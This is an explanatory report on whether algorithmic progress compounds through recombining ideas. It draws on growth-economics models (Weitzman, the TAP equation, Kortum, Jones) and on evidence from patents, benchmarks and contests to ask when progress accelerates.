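# Whether Software and Algorithmic Progress Compounds Through Recombination of Ideas

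## What it means for algorithmic progress to compound

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Algorithmic progress means improving such procedures so that they produce the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. Better hardware, by contrast, makes every calculation cheaper whatever the procedure. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated that the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as the gains from hardware.

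Programmers often make new algorithms by combining or modifying old ones, which this report calls recombination. Robert Houdart, who wrote the chess engine Houdini, credited one open-source engine for the way Houdini spreads its work over several processors and another for many of its search techniques. Recombination could create a loop in which each new program adds reusable parts, more parts allow more combinations, and some of those combinations turn out to be useful new programs. If the loop is strong enough, software progress leads to more software progress, and people who expect this say that progress "compounds". The word can refer to two claims with very different consequences, and distinguishing them requires a unit for measuring progress.

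### A unit for better methods

Computer scientists have long judged a sorting method by the number of operations it needs to sort a list. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied the same approach to machine learning in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They fixed a level of performance and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP) that successive designs needed in training to reach it. AI researchers call this amount of calculation "compute".

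In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to single improvements, measuring each by its compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained the old way with 100 units of compute scores 60 percent on a test, and with a new technique and the same compute it scores 70 percent. If the old way would have needed 500 units to reach 70 percent, the compute-equivalent gain is 500/100, or 5. Both methods have to make the best use of their compute, or the ratio partly measures bad tuning.

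Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain. The developer used 100 units to get a result that once took 500, so the effective compute is 500. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of how much effective compute grew for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied 300,000-fold growth in compute by a gain in efficiency of about 25-fold, which gives growth of about 7.5 million-fold. They described that part of their paper as more speculative than the rest.

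A gain measured on one task may not carry over to others. A gain of 5 on an arithmetic test may come from teaching a model to use a calculator, which does not improve its translations, whereas five times the training compute tends to help with most tasks. The gain can also vary with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines it as a function, f(C), such that the new method matches the old method's performance at compute C while using only C/f(C). In the example, f(500) is 5, but the developer can count on matching the old method's 60 percent with 20 units only if f is constant.

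Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that effective compute fails as a measure in the case of distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation greatly lowers the cost of reaching a capability that the large model already has, but it does not let a developer at the frontier reach a new capability with the same budget.

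In AI, the term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading. Analysts usually apply it to any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, including gains from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that data accounts for a large fraction of this progress, though he bases this on experience in the field, without detailed measurements. This matters for recombination because a cleaner dataset is not obviously a component that people can combine with others.

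### Two meanings of "compound"

One meaning is that gains multiply. If a team finds a 10 percent improvement every month, its efficiency after a year is about 3.1 times what it was at the start (1.1^12). Adding the gains instead of multiplying them would give 2.2 times. The growth rate stays at 10 percent a month, and the twelfth improvement is no easier to find than the first. Claims about language models usually take this form. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* opens with three such claims, in which the compute required halves every six to eight months. This means efficiency grows about 9 to 12 percent a month.

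The other meaning of compounding is that each discovery makes the next one come sooner, so the growth rate itself rises. The recombination loop seems to imply this stronger claim, but evidence that gains multiply does not establish it.

A toy example shows how far the two diverge. A team of fixed size works on a program that starts with an efficiency of 1. After one month, the team makes its first discovery, which raises efficiency by 10 percent. The program's efficiency after that depends on the rule for later discoveries.

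If each monthly discovery adds a tenth of the *original* efficiency, the program's efficiency grows linearly, but if each one multiplies the *current* efficiency by 1.1, it grows exponentially.

If finds also become more frequent in proportion to efficiency, perhaps because the team uses the program itself to look for improvements, the second find takes 1/1.1 months, or about 28 days, the next takes 1/1.21 months, and so on. These waiting times add up to exactly 11 months, even though the series is infinite. An unlimited number of finds would therefore occur by the end of month 11, and efficiency would go to infinity on that date. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. In a real program, some limit outside the formula would stop this from happening.

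Monthly gains may also shrink. If each percentage gain is nine tenths of the one before (10 percent, 9, 8.1 and so on), the program's efficiency approaches a ceiling of about 2.65 times its starting level. Under other schedules, such as gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on, efficiency has no ceiling but still grows very slowly, taking more than fifty years to double.

| Rule for later finds | Curve | Month 6 | Month 10 | Month 24 |
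|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.1 | Linear | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Each multiplies by 1.1 | Exponential | 1.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Each multiplies by 1.1, and finds speed up with efficiency | Hyperbolic | 2.1 | 10.8 | None (infinite at month 11) |
| Each gain is nine tenths of the last | Slowing | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

For the first six months the four curves are hard to tell apart, and with noisy data nobody could do it.

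A rising growth rate does not by itself imply that efficiency will become infinite at some date. If discoveries become more frequent as past discoveries accumulate, rather than as efficiency rises, the percentage growth rate of efficiency still climbs without limit, but efficiency stays finite at every date. Recombination might well work this way, since it depends on the number of ideas available to combine, not on how fast a program runs.

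Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It depends on the elasticity of the pace of improvement, dA/dt, with respect to algorithmic efficiency, A. This is the percentage by which dA/dt changes when A rises by 1 percent and all outside inputs, such as the number of researchers, stay fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate of A falls as A grows. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, a case they call a knife-edge. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as A grows, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

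In the toy example, the elasticity is 0 when gains add, because the pace of improvement never changes, and 1 when they multiply. It is 2 when discoveries also come faster as efficiency rises, because a higher A then makes each discovery larger and brings it sooner. In the case of shrinking gains, it is negative, because even the absolute improvement falls from month to month.

When the elasticity is above 1, its exact value greatly affects how quickly growth accelerates. If dA/dt = cA^ε, with a constant elasticity ε above 1 and A starting at 1, the formula gives an infinite A after a time of 1/(c(ε − 1)). With c set in each case so that A reaches 1.1 after one month, as in the toy example, that time is 11 months for an elasticity of 2 and nearly nine years for an elasticity of 1.1. The elasticity can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely,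 in which one component improves quickly until an unimproved component holds back the whole system.

Exponential growth on a historical chart doesn't establish that progress compounds unless research inputs stayed fixed. Suppose each discovery adds a fixed amount to efficiency, but the team grows by 10 percent a month and makes discoveries in proportion to its size. Efficiency still eventually grows exponentially, with all of the acceleration coming from hiring. An exponential record is therefore compatible with an elasticity of 1 and constant research effort, or with a much lower elasticity and rising effort.

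Better algorithms could also speed up research in two ways. They may provide material that researchers recombine into new ideas, and in AI they also produce more capable models, which can do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of these two effects. To use invented figures, a strength of 0.6 from recombination and 0.5 from AI researchers would total 1.1, which is enough for acceleration, although neither effect would be enough alone. An acceleration in AI research would therefore not show that recombination caused it.

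### Why "accelerating" depends on the measure

The discussion above assumes that efficiency is the right measure to plot. Grace warns that progress which slows by one measure is "always accelerating by some other measure", and gives chess as an example.

Suppose engineers double the speed of a chess program ten times. The number of board positions it examines in a given time rises 1,024-fold, which is an exponential curve when plotted against the number of doublings. Search depth, the number of moves the program looks ahead, behaves differently, because each further level multiplies the positions to examine. Grace cites an estimate that one more level takes a sixfold increase in speed. Each doubling then buys about 0.4 of a level, and ten doublings buy not quite four. (Grace calls this growth logarithmic, which is how depth relates to speed. Against the number of doublings it is a straight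 line.)

Elo ratings measure playing strength by the odds of winning, so a given difference in points means the same expected score anywhere on the scale. Grace reports folklore among chess programmers that each doubling of processor speed adds 60 points, so ten doublings would add about 600. But older experiments in the same report suggest that the gains shrink as programs get stronger. An extra level of search added about 200 points to programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less to stronger ones. So the same ten improvements produce accelerating growth in positions searched, steady growth in depth, and probably diminishing gains in Elo.

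Accuracy percentages can also mislead. Hernandez and Brown note that going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89 to 94 percent. Both are gains of 5 points, but the first cuts errors by a factor of about 500 and the second by a factor of less than 2.

When the question is whether a process of self-improvement would accelerate, Grace suggests that the right measure of output is "probably the same one with which we measure inputs". If better software matters because it lets a team run more experiments on the same machines, the input is compute. Compute-equivalent gain is then a natural choice, since cutting the compute each experiment needs to a third is much like tripling the machines. If better software matters because it provides more parts to combine, the input is something like usable ideas. Compute-equivalent gain is then only a proxy, and perhaps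 a poor one, because one big idea and fifty small ones can produce the same gain.

The units of the intermediate quantities do not matter, so long as the loop returns to the unit it started from. Cunningham and colleagues note this for the route through AI researchers, where efficiency raises capability and capability raises research effort. Squaring the capability score makes capability respond twice as strongly to efficiency and research effort respond half as strongly to capability, so the product of the two responses is unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues also warn against stopping halfway round the loop, because efficiency can accelerate while capability does not, for example if capability has a hard ceiling.

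The hyperbolic curve is less sensitive to the choice of scale than the other curves. Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line, so whether progress looks "exponential" or "linear" may depend only on the scale. The logarithm of the hyperbolic curve still goes to infinity at month 11. Only a measure with a maximum, such as percentage accuracy, would hide this divergence.

Even with a fixed unit, one must still choose a reference algorithm, the older method against which the gain is measured. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger language models that all use one modern design. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, a type of network that was standard before 2017, but stays constant at a factor of 2 when measured against a plainer version of the modern design.

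### The links in the chain

Recombination produces acceleration only if several steps succeed in turn. Researchers must first generate combinations of ideas, and the number of possible combinations may grow very fast as ideas accumulate. They must then test the combinations, because most are presumably worthless and even a good one improves nothing until someone identifies it. Together, these two steps determine how often researchers find improvements.

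For progress to compound, improvements must also work in combination. The usual assumption is that a twofold and a threefold improvement together make a sixfold one, but Hernandez and Brown cautioned that efficiency gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. If researchers find the easy improvements first, later gains will be smaller or take more effort, which works against compounding. Compute also affects progress, because experiments use it and because some improvements reach their full benefit only in large training runs. Gains that come from growth in compute can therefore look as if they came from a growing stock of ideas.

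## How combining old ideas multiplies the possible new ones

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to plant breeding. An agricultural station crosses existing varieties to get new ones, and in the model researchers combine two old ideas and work to find out whether the pair yields anything useful. Most pairs fail, but the successes join the stock of ideas, and researchers can combine them with everything else in the next round. Weitzman's example is Thomas Edison, who combined thousands of filament materials with the rest of his lamp before he found one that worked. Once the light bulb existed, inventors could use it as a part in desk lamps and headlights.

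The online essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* includes a worked example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 different pairs (100 × 99 / 2). If 1 percent of pairs are useful, researchers who test them all find 49 new ideas, rounding down, and the stock rises to 149. Those 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs. Researchers have already tried 4,950 of them, which leaves 6,076 untried pairs and about 61 more useful ideas. Repeating the calculation gives this table:

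| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Useful new ideas | Growth in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 | 41% |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 | 52% |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 | 90% |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 | 219% |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 | 874% |
| 7 | 18,889 | 176,508,825 | 1,765,088 | about 9,300% |

Over the first three rounds, the growth looks exponential, at roughly 50 percent a round. The rate jumps to 90 percent in round 4, and in round 6 the new ideas outnumber all earlier ones by almost nine to one. After that, the number of digits in the total number of ideas roughly doubles every round.

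Growth accelerates because a new idea can pair with every idea already in the stock. If 1 percent of pairs prove useful, a new idea leads to one useful successor on average when the stock holds 100 ideas, and to 20 when it holds 2,000. Growth from a small stock may never take off. Starting from 40 ideas, researchers find about 8 new ideas in the first round, 3 in the second and 2 in the third, and the stock levels off near 55. At this success rate, the stock must start at about 50 ideas or more for growth to accelerate.

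The table assumes that researchers test every pair. The essay supposes that each test costs $1 million. US output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, enough to pay for about 21 million tests. Round 6 would take about 8 percent of that output, and round 7 would take more than eight times as much as the whole economy produced. After that, extra ideas no longer speed up progress, because researchers can't test all the pairs they already have.

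Weitzman's main conclusion was that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to process potential ideas into usable form, not by the capacity to generate them. If each useful idea earns enough to fund a fixed number of further tests, the combinatorial explosion gives way to exponential growth. In software, a test mostly takes researchers' time and compute.

### Combinations of any size

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. The space shuttle was not in the adjacent possible before rocketry, for example. Kauffman and his co-authors turned this idea, the theory of the adjacent possible (TAP), into an equation. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, give it as

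M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ aᵢ · C(M(t), i), summed from i = 1 to i = M(t).

M(t) is the number of distinct items (tools, goods or ideas) at step t, and i is the number of items in a combination. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M(t). The coefficient aᵢ is the chance that a given combination of i items produces a new item during the step. It gets smaller as i rises, because more parts are harder to fit together. The term for i = 1 covers changes to a single item, such as improving the shape of an axe.

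Four items allow 15 combinations (4 single items, 6 pairs, 4 triples and 1 set of all four), and five items allow 31. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) explains that adding one item at least doubles the options because the new item can replace an old one in anything that was possible before.

Because of this doubling, the number of items grows very slowly for a long time and then explodes. Suppose there are two items to start, single-item changes don't count, and every larger combination has a 1 percent chance of producing a new item at each step. With only one possible combination, the first new item takes about 100 steps to appear. Three items allow 4 combinations, so the next takes about 25 steps. The waits after that are about 9 steps, 4 steps and less than 2. The rules never change, but most of the time is spent waiting for the first one or two new items.

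Cortês and colleagues calculated that the number of items passes ten billion after 85 steps with these settings. They let M take fractional values, which shortens the early waits. With a success chance of 1 in 10,000, the explosion takes 7,800 steps, so a lower success rate delays it but doesn't prevent it.

Combining items in pairs is enough to produce this result. Steel and colleagues studied a version in which time runs continuously and chance decides which combinations succeed. They proved that the number of items reaches infinity in a finite time, with probability 1, if combinations of some size from two upward have a fixed chance of success, the process can get started, and items never disappear. Doubling the number of items quadruples the number of pairs, so the pace of discovery has an elasticity of 2 with respect to the number of items. If new items came only from changes to single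 items, the elasticity would be 1 and growth would be exponential.

If items can disappear, the process either explodes or dies out. Steel and colleagues ran ten simulations that started with 10 items and gave each item a 1 percent chance of disappearing per step. Seven exploded and three ended with no items.

The infinity is an artefact of treating time as continuous, as Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto stress in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024). When the process moves in steps, each step adds a finite number of items, so the total stays finite at every date. The date at which the continuous formula reaches infinity is therefore not a forecast, though growth is still far faster than exponential.

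Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*. In their model, M is the number of distinct types of goods, and combinations include at most four. They calculated world output with a standard formula, M × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is population. They started with either 50 or 88 types of goods in AD 1 and chose settings that gave a reasonable fit to world output up to 2015. The simulated economy stays nearly flat for most of that time and then takes off. On their account, people tinkered in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, and a takeoff was bound to happen somewhere without a special cause such as English institutions or Protestant religion.

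The fit is weak evidence that recombination was the cause. Koppl and colleagues tuned the settings to match the curve and used historical population growth, which has a similar shape, as an input. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that outside factors, such as mass production and international trade, could also explain the curve by raising the rate of innovation over a century or two. Koppl and colleagues are wary of extrapolating, and cite a 1960 article in *Science* that fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted "doomsday" for 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of the article, well before it reached the pace the curve predicted.

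Steady growth is no more reliable a guide to the future than accelerating growth. Cortês and colleagues simulated a case in which changes to single items add 1 percent per step and each larger combination has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new item. The number of items grows exponentially for about 200 steps, with almost no sign of what comes next. Then, with only about 17 items in existence, combinations become the main source of new items and the total explodes. If software followed this equation, decades of steady progress would not rule out a later explosion, so we can't tell from the growth record alone whether the equation applies.

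### Why novelties can also slow down

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) also starts from the adjacent possible, but in its model novelties usually become rarer. The model is an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a word, a song or an idea. At each step someone draws a ball at random, writes down its colour, and returns it with ρ extra copies. If the colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls in new colours. The extra copies represent the habit of returning to familiar things, and the new colours represent the possibilities that a novelty opens up.

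With ρ = 4 and ν = 2, the urn holds roughly 4t balls after t draws, nearly all of them in colours already drawn. Let D be the number of different colours drawn so far. The first draw of each colour used up one unseen colour and added three, so the urn contains about 2D unseen colours. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is therefore about 2D/(4t), or D/(2t). This makes D grow as the square root of t, so a hundred times as many draws gives only ten times as many novelties.

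In general, D grows as t^(ν/ρ) when ν is smaller than ρ. Linguists know this pattern as Heaps' law, under which new words appear more slowly as a text gets longer. When ν is larger than ρ, novelties arrive at a steady rate per draw.

Tria and colleagues found exponents between 0.45 and 0.78 in books, online music listening, Wikipedia editing and the tagging of web pages. Many of these novelties are new only to one person, such as a years-old song that a listener plays for the first time. The data therefore support the model as a description of exploration more than of invention. Tria and colleagues also treat recombination itself as a "black box", since the urn's rules don't specify how old items produce new ones.

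Novelties in the urn help to produce other novelties. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) reports that in an older urn model without this effect, the number of different colours grows only logarithmically. Novelties also lead to more novelties in the TAP equation, but growth there is explosive, while in the urn it slows.

The models differ in two main assumptions. In the urn, a novelty opens up a fixed number of possibilities, ν + 1, however many ideas already exist. In the TAP equation, it opens up more possibilities as the stock grows. The urn also allows only one draw per step, so there can never be more than one novelty per step, whereas in the TAP equation every combination gets a chance at every step. Changing one assumption at a time shows what each contributes, if the chance of success per attempt stays fixed:

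| | A novelty opens a fixed number of possibilities | A novelty opens more possibilities as the stock grows |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | Linear at most | Linear at most |
| Every possibility attempted at every step | Exponential | Explosive |

An explosion requires both a growing supply of possibilities and unlimited testing. New colours also appear more slowly in the urn because familiar ones crowd them out. Similarly, a research group that spent most of its time reusing known methods would find new ones more slowly.

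Unlimited testing is the less realistic of the two requirements. As the psychohistory essay points out, 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. No number of researchers or computers could try them all. This is a more extreme form of Weitzman's processing limit, because the combinations can be of any size.

The urn model measures time in draws, not years. If the exponent is 0.5 and the total number of draws doubles every year, the number of novelties grows exponentially, by about 41 percent a year (√2 ≈ 1.41), even though each draw is less and less likely to produce anything new.

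### Whether a fixed success rate is plausible

In the TAP equation, a combination is less likely to work the more ideas it contains, but its chance of working does not fall as the stock of ideas grows. A pair has the same chance whether it comes from a stock of 100 ideas or 100,000. The proof of an explosion depends on this assumption.

The equation also allows failed combinations to be retried indefinitely. In the case with two items and a 1 percent success rate, the only available combination fails about 100 times before it works. If researchers could test it just once, as in the example of pairs, the process would end there 99 times out of 100. Cortês and colleagues note a related flaw in the equation, that it recounts the same new items at each later step. Correcting this barely slows growth when every combination succeeds, but they have no simple correction for lower success rates.

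Repeated attempts at the same combination make some sense in an economy with millions of tinkerers, where one person may succeed where another failed. There is less reason to retry an algorithm that gives the same result on every run, though a later change in hardware or data could justify it.

Patents offer a rough test. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes the patent office assigns to the technologies in each invention. Most patents combine existing technologies, as 77 percent have at least two codes and very few new codes have appeared since the late nineteenth century. About 60 percent of patents contain a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, a share that has barely changed in two centuries.

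However, that steady 60 percent is a share of patents, not the share of possible combinations that succeed. Youn and colleagues found a widening gap between the number of possible combinations and the number that inventors have patented. The roughly 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs. If even 1 percent were useful, there would be about 130 million useful pairs, but the office had granted only several million patents of any kind by 2010.

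The share of possible combinations that turn into inventions is small and falling. The patent record can't show whether this is because a smaller share would work or because inventors are trying a smaller share, as Weitzman's processing limit implies. Some combinations are missing because nobody needs them, such as the "espresso-making toothbrushes" that Youn and colleagues mention. The distinction matters for forecasting growth because testing more combinations would help much more in the second case than in the first.

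If ideas combine in pairs and this yield stays constant, the pace of invention is proportional to the square of the stock of ideas, so percentage growth speeds up. If the yield halves each time the stock doubles, the pace is proportional to the stock, and growth is exponential. If the yield falls faster than that, percentage growth slows.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, plotted the pace of US patenting against the stock of existing patents. The pace rose in proportion to the stock during the industrial revolution, and only with its square root from then until the 1990s. For the period after 1980, the paper gives two estimates of the power of the stock with which the pace rose, one of about 2 and one of 1.5. If each possible pair of existing patents yielded new patents at a constant rate, the power would be 2.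 In the square-root period, the yield per possible pair must therefore have fallen by almost two thirds each time the stock doubled.

They also extrapolated the most recent stretch to an infinite number of patents in 2027, though they conceded that economic conditions and changes at the patent office had affected the data. Bellina and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in US patents since 1900. The number of inventors was presumably growing too, so some of the rise in patenting would have happened without any feedback from the stock of ideas. The patent record gives little support to a fixed success rate over the long run.

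One reason for a falling yield is that ideas go out of date. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) dropped the 2027 forecast and examined this possibility. In one version of its model, the chance that inventors reuse an old idea falls exponentially with the number of inventions made since. Growth looks hyperbolic at first, but eventually old ideas drop out of use as fast as new ones arrive, so the usable stock stops growing and inventions come at a constant rate.

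If ideas fade more slowly, the outcome depends on how slowly. Solé and colleagues also considered a chance of reuse that falls as a power γ of an idea's age, measured by the number of inventions made since. When inventions combine pairs of ideas, growth is still explosive if γ is below one half, exponential at one half, and slower than exponential above it. When they combine more ideas, growth can be explosive despite faster ageing, and the threshold for triples is two thirds.

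Algorithms don't wear out, but programmers stop building on many of them when something better comes along. A new method adds to the stock of useful parts if it works alongside the old ones. If it replaces an old one, the stock may hardly grow, even though the software improves.

The success rate could also rise. The psychohistory essay suggests that AI might help researchers pick out viable combinations, and Weitzman found that growth can become infinite if ideas get easier to combine. Even if the success rate stays constant, a count of useful ideas ignores differences in their quality, which the economist Charles Jones made central to a later model.

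## Why testing and choosing can turn an explosion into steady growth

The models in the previous section count useful ideas, so every success adds to the total. In software, often only the best idea matters. A program needs one routine for sorting lists, so if programmers have tried a thousand, only the fastest affects the program's speed. An enormous increase in the number of ideas may therefore bring only a modest improvement.

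### Growth from record-breaking ideas

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models research as a series of random draws. Each draw is an idea for producing some good, with a quality that comes from a fixed probability distribution. Producers use the best idea so far. Kortum wanted to explain why US patenting stayed roughly constant for forty years while the number of researchers rose sharply.

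If K + 1 ideas are drawn one after another from the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, each is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the latest one sets a record is therefore 1/(K + 1), or about 1/K when K is large. The first idea always sets a record, the second does so half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. Adding up these chances gives an average of about 7.5 records in a thousand ideas and 14.4 in a million. This average rises with the logarithm of the number of ideas.

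Suppose that each patent is a record, and that the total number of ideas doubles every 20 years because the research workforce keeps growing. Each good then gets about 0.7 new patents every 20 years. The rate of patenting stays constant, while the number of researchers per patent doubles every 20 years.

Steady patenting produces steady percentage growth in productivity only if each new record beats the old one by the same percentage on average. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, a working-paper version of the model, proved that only a Pareto distribution has this property. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is 1/x^β, and a smaller β means a heavier tail. With β = 2, one idea in 4 has a quality above 2, one in 16 above 4, and one in 64 above 8, so each doubling of quality needs four times as many draws, no matter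 how good the best idea already is. In general, the growth rate of the best quality equals the growth rate of the number of draws divided by β.

For simplicity, Kortum left out any effect of past discoveries on new ones, so the model contains no recombination. Growth continues only because the number of researchers keeps rising. With a fixed number of researchers and β = 2, the best quality would grow only as the square root of time.

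### Combinations under a thin tail

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, added combinations to this framework. Each idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Jones also dropped the Pareto assumption, since there is no obvious reason for ideas to have such a heavy tail.

The main result follows from the 1/K rule. If the next draw has about a 1/K chance of beating the best so far, the best so far must be near the quality that only one draw in K exceeds. Luck can put it somewhat higher or lower, but Jones proved that this relationship holds on average for any continuous distribution.

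Now suppose that the chance of a recipe exceeding a given quality halves with each extra unit of quality, so that one recipe in 2 is better than 1 and one in 2^x is better than x. This is an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Researchers who have evaluated all 2^N recipes can expect the best to have a quality of about N, because only one recipe in 2^N is better than that. Each new ingredient therefore doubles the number of recipes but raises the expected quality of the best one by only about one unit.

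With 10 ingredients, for example, there are 1,024 recipes, and the best has a quality of about 10. Doubling the ingredients to 20 gives about a million recipes and a best quality of about 20. Doubling them again to 40 gives about a trillion recipes, but the best quality only doubles, to about 40. If the number of ingredients doubles every ten years, the best quality does too, which is steady exponential growth of about 7 percent a year.

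The table compares this case with three others. All of them start with 1,024 draws. The thin tail is the exponential one above, and the heavy tail is the Pareto distribution with β = 2.

| Tail | Number of draws | Best quality at the start | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Quadruples each period | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | Linear |
| Heavy | Quadruples each period | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Exponential |
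| Thin | 2^N, with N doubling each period | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | Exponential |
| Heavy | 2^N, with N doubling each period | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion | Faster than exponential |

So combinations alone don't determine whether growth explodes, and not every thin tail gives steady growth. If quality follows a bell curve, the best recipe improves exponentially, at half the growth rate of N. If the *logarithm* of quality follows a bell curve, growth is faster than exponential. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, has a tail thinner than the bell curve's, and even 2^N draws from it give only linear growth. Steady growth therefore depends on the shape of the extreme tail, which is hard to observe because so few ideas lie there.

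Steady growth also depends on a growing supply of ingredients. In Jones's full model, researchers add ingredients at a rate proportional to R^λ × N^φ, where R is the number of researchers, N is the number of existing ingredients, λ allows for duplicated work, and φ measures how much existing ingredients help with evaluating new ones. Under an exponential tail, quality is proportional to N, so φ is also the elasticity of the pace of improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use to tell whether growth sustains itself. Jones assumes that φ is below 1, which means percentage growth would fade if the number of researchers stopped rising. The steady growth in this model comes from population growth, as it does in Kortum's.

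A study of drugs suggests that new ingredients can become scarce. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the small chemical structures that govern a molecule's properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs were new combinations of known groups. Only 13 percent contained a group that no earlier drug had used, and that share had been falling. In Jones's model, a slowdown in new ingredients would slow growth. In Teng's model, recombination keeps growth going even as new ingredients become rare, and growth eventually falls to zero without recombination.

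### What patents and publications show

New records arrive at a constant rate in Kortum's model, where the number of draws grows exponentially, but they arrive faster and faster in Jones's. Going from 10 to 20 ingredients in the example above yields about 7 records, going from 20 to 40 yields about 14, and going from 40 to 80 yields about 28. Each record adds about 1.4 units of quality on average, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, but growth stays steady because records also become more frequent.

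Jones tested Kortum's model with patents. US inventors received about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the model. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the patent office granted 390,000 in total, including those to foreigners. By Jones's reckoning, Kortum's model would turn this rise into an eightfold increase in the rate of economic growth, which did not happen. But Kortum left foreign patents out because most of the research behind them took place abroad. Jones counts them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from.

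Changes in patent law may explain some of the increase in patenting since the 1980s. Jones therefore looked at the period from 1950 to 1990, mostly before those changes, and found that patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes. Jones also used other researchers' count of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. This count increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it barely rose between 1950 and 1980. Academic publications have grown by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970, depending on the database.

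Jones concludes that the evidence fits the combinatorial model better, but concedes that none of these measures is perfect. The measures suggest that the flow of new ideas has increased, but this doesn't establish that ideas have a thin tail, because a publication need not improve on anything before it. Kortum's model also assumes a fixed number of goods. If new kinds of goods keep appearing, each with its own records to break, total patenting would rise even under a Pareto tail, with no change in the rate of productivity growth.

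### A similar test for algorithms

To run the analogous test for algorithms, researchers would fix a task and an amount of compute, list every method in the order it was tried, and note which ones set records and by how much. With a Pareto tail, records would keep bringing the same compute-equivalent gain on average, but with an exponential tail, the percentage gains would shrink, and steady progress would require increasingly frequent records.

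Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks and found that later improvements were usually smaller. In their fitted curve, the tenth improvement is about a quarter as large as the first, measured by the change in the log odds of an error. If quality means the odds of a correct answer, this result falls between the predictions for a Pareto tail, where improvements don't shrink, and an exponential tail, where the tenth improvement is one tenth as large as the first.

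This is weak evidence about the tail. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and Erdil and Sevilla could not tell whether the distribution of improvement sizes followed a power law or fell off exponentially. The models that set later records often used more compute as well as better methods. The data also leave out most failed attempts, so they can't show how many draws each record took.

Contests document failures better. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, mostly from data-science contests but also from programming contests, 385 AI tasks and other fields. Record-breaking solutions were much more common than the 1/K rule predicts, though they became rarer over time.

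Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which people sometimes start afresh but otherwise take the best solution so far and change one component until it improves. For a large number of attempts n, the number of records then grows roughly as n/ln n, so it rises about fiftyfold between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt. It would less than double if each attempt were an independent draw.

Refining the best existing solution is a form of recombination, since the new version keeps most of the old parts. But it breaks Kortum's and Jones's assumption that draws are independent. It also makes the patent test harder to interpret, because more refining could make records more frequent, whatever the shape of the tail. More records don't necessarily mean faster progress, since many refinements may be tiny.

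### Whether anyone could evaluate every recipe

Jones's result requires researchers to find the best of all 2^N recipes that can be made from N ingredients. A team that can barely test every combination of 40 ingredients would need twice the capacity for 41 and about a thousand times the capacity for 50. Weitzman's limit on processing ideas applies here too. If the number of tests grows only exponentially, as a research budget might, and recipe quality has an exponential tail, the best recipe found improves linearly.

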